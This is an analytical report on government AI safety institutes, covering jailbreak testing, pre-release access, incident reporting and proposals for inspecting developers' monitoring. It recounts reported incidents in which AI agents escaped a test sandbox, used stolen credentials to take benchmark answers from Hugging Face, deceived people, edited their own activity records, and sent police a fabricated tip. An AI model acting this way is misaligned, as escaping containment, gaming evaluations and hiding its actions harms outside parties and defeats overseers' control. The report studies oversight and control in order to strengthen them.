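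Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but NIST referred readers to them for the "concrete security improvements" that followed its work. According to OpenAI, the British institute itself judged that the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger.

It is also unclear whether someone else would have found the same faults. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, and both companies used additional outside testers. UK AISI had inside access and did not risk being banned, so it also found some faults that criminals would have struggled to find. Repairing those faults may have prevented little misuse.

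The repairs may not protect a model for long either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The next month, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. An institute is therefore more useful if it keeps attacking a product than if it tests it only once.

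Delayed releases are harder to document than repairs. OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and Anthropic withdrew Fable because of an export order, but neither case shows that an institute's finding delayed a release.

### What governments did with the findings

British ministers have used UK AISI's work mainly in warnings, such as those based on its Mythos results and its November letter. The American institute has agreed to help with federal purchasing, which is a more direct use, but its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to freeze Fable and Mythos.

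It is hard to trace a decision to an institute, even when policy moves in the direction the institute recommends. ITPro reports that two British pilots used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the time taken to repair known weaknesses fell from 50 days to eight, with help from a central monitoring service. UK AISI's cyber results may have persuaded ministers to take the threat seriously, but the monitoring service is a more likely cause of the faster repairs.

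Increased funding is also weak evidence that an institute works. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers announced an extra £120 million for the institute two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ministers were evidently worried, and might have given the institute the money whatever its record.

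### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, except that agents could install software packages through an internal service.

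The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach other machines and then the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. Using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, they found a way to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and took test solutions from its database. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July.

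Testing before public release could not have caught this breach. One of the models was still in development, so an institute testing it shortly before launch would have done so after the breach. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family of models that the Commerce Department had tested before the public launch. But such tests examine the model with the safeguards that customers will get. The breach happened because OpenAI had removed some safeguards and relied on a test environment with a security flaw.

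An institute's results could still have warned OpenAI to expect an escape. But UK AISI was not careful enough itself, even though it had measured these abilities for years. Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began its own evaluation with live internet access, and that evaluation went wrong.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that identifying such behaviour and sharing the findings was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". He has a point, because the institute had never seen an agent deceive real people in this way, and ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that one agent edited its earlier activity when challenged. But the people it tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

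Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* compares these two incidents with Anthropic's breaches of three organisations. The causes differed, but all the failures happened during evaluations with weakened safeguards or permissive settings, not in ordinary commercial use.

### What access during training would require

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself,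 but the Hugging Face breach supports both points.

An inspector would need to examine monitoring like the kind OpenAI later used. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that review its reasoning and use of tools, and staff who respond to alerts. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July breach through this system, it raised an alert at a point about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

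The replay is a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened. A real escape in September is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began to review the alert three minutes later. But outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of these times, and they don't know how many escapes the system has missed.

It would make more sense for an institute to inspect this monitoring than to do it for the developers, because it could not spare the staff. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so one post at each of six developers would take 30, almost a third of UK AISI's technical staff. To inspect the monitoring, institute staff could stage a harmless escape without warning and time how long the company took to stop it. They would need a list of the models in training or internal use, records that the agents cannot alter, permission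 to question engineers, and a right to report their findings to ministers.

Developers are negotiating similar access with private evaluators. Anthropic's first private evaluator is Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A government institute would not have that conflict of interest.

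Publication would also be a problem for an institute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic later said evaluators it had worked with before could decide for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not approve the whole text. The parties also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An institute could hardly accept that, since much of its value comes from comparing developers.

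### Who has the task

No government has yet given its institute a right to inspect training. The closest American response is the October guide from NIST and two security agencies. The agencies ask developers to report incidents and near misses voluntarily to the US institute and an NSA centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, according to National Law Review. The institute could learn a lot from such reports, but it would get them only after the event and only from willing developers. The guide also recommends that outside evaluators check a developer's controls, but the institute has no announced role as an evaluator.

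In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guide is written for developers, not for the organisations their agents attack. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip.

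MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incidents and bring developers and evaluators together to discuss how to contain agents. After the British incident, OpenAI also promised to convene national institutes and other testers to agree on safer practices.

Britain asked UK AISI to help develop responses to incidents involving AI agents, and is setting up a separate unit to investigate them. In August, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer had called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the government's October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Australia's proposed law would go further, and a parliamentary committee there wants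 evaluators to have employee-like access.

### Outside assessments

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, studied the British, American and Japanese institutes in 2024 and recorded complaints that they specialised too narrowly and might duplicate the work of existing bodies. The faults repaired in 2025 partly answer those complaints, because finding them took a combination of skills in AI, computer security and biology that few public bodies had. But duplication has become a more serious concern in Washington now that the NSA also tests models for cyber abilities.

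Other critics doubt the tests themselves. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, said it was very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting.

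This criticism is strongest when a test suggests that a model is safe. A working jailbreak is a fault whether or not the test can predict anything else, and the developer can fix it. The case for the institutes is therefore stronger when they look for faults than when they judge whether a model is safe.

Industry views UK AISI favourably. The trade association techUK calls it one of Britain's "most credible contributions" to AI internationally. The Commons business committee, which has less reason than industry to praise a testing body without powers, also valued its expertise enough to want it as technical adviser to a regulator.

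The institutes' cost is modest by the industry's standards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year, about two and a half times UK AISI's basic budget. A stronger objection than cost is that the institutes employ scarce specialists who might find more faults if they worked for a developer. There they would see more of the models but be less free to warn a government.

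### Signs to look for in 2027

A reader could judge an institute next year by a few facts that it or its government could publish without revealing anything dangerous.

| Indicator | Position in late 2026 | Convincing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1 | A public list of major models, with test dates and refusals |
| Repairs | Mostly known from developers' accounts | Dates of each finding and repair, and a second test by the institute |
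| Assessments of named models | Apparently none from the US institute since July | New reports that cover American models as well as Chinese ones |
| Incident reports | Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach after three months | Notice within days |
| Access to training and internal use | Private evaluators have the widest announced terms | An institute inspects a developer's monitoring |
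| Government response | Ministers can ignore a finding without explanation | Written replies by a deadline |

A fall in the number of repairs could mean that the models had improved or that the testers had missed more flaws. A developer could help show which by planting flaws in a test version. If an institute found 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, it would probably have missed about three real flaws, assuming planted and real flaws were equally hard to find.
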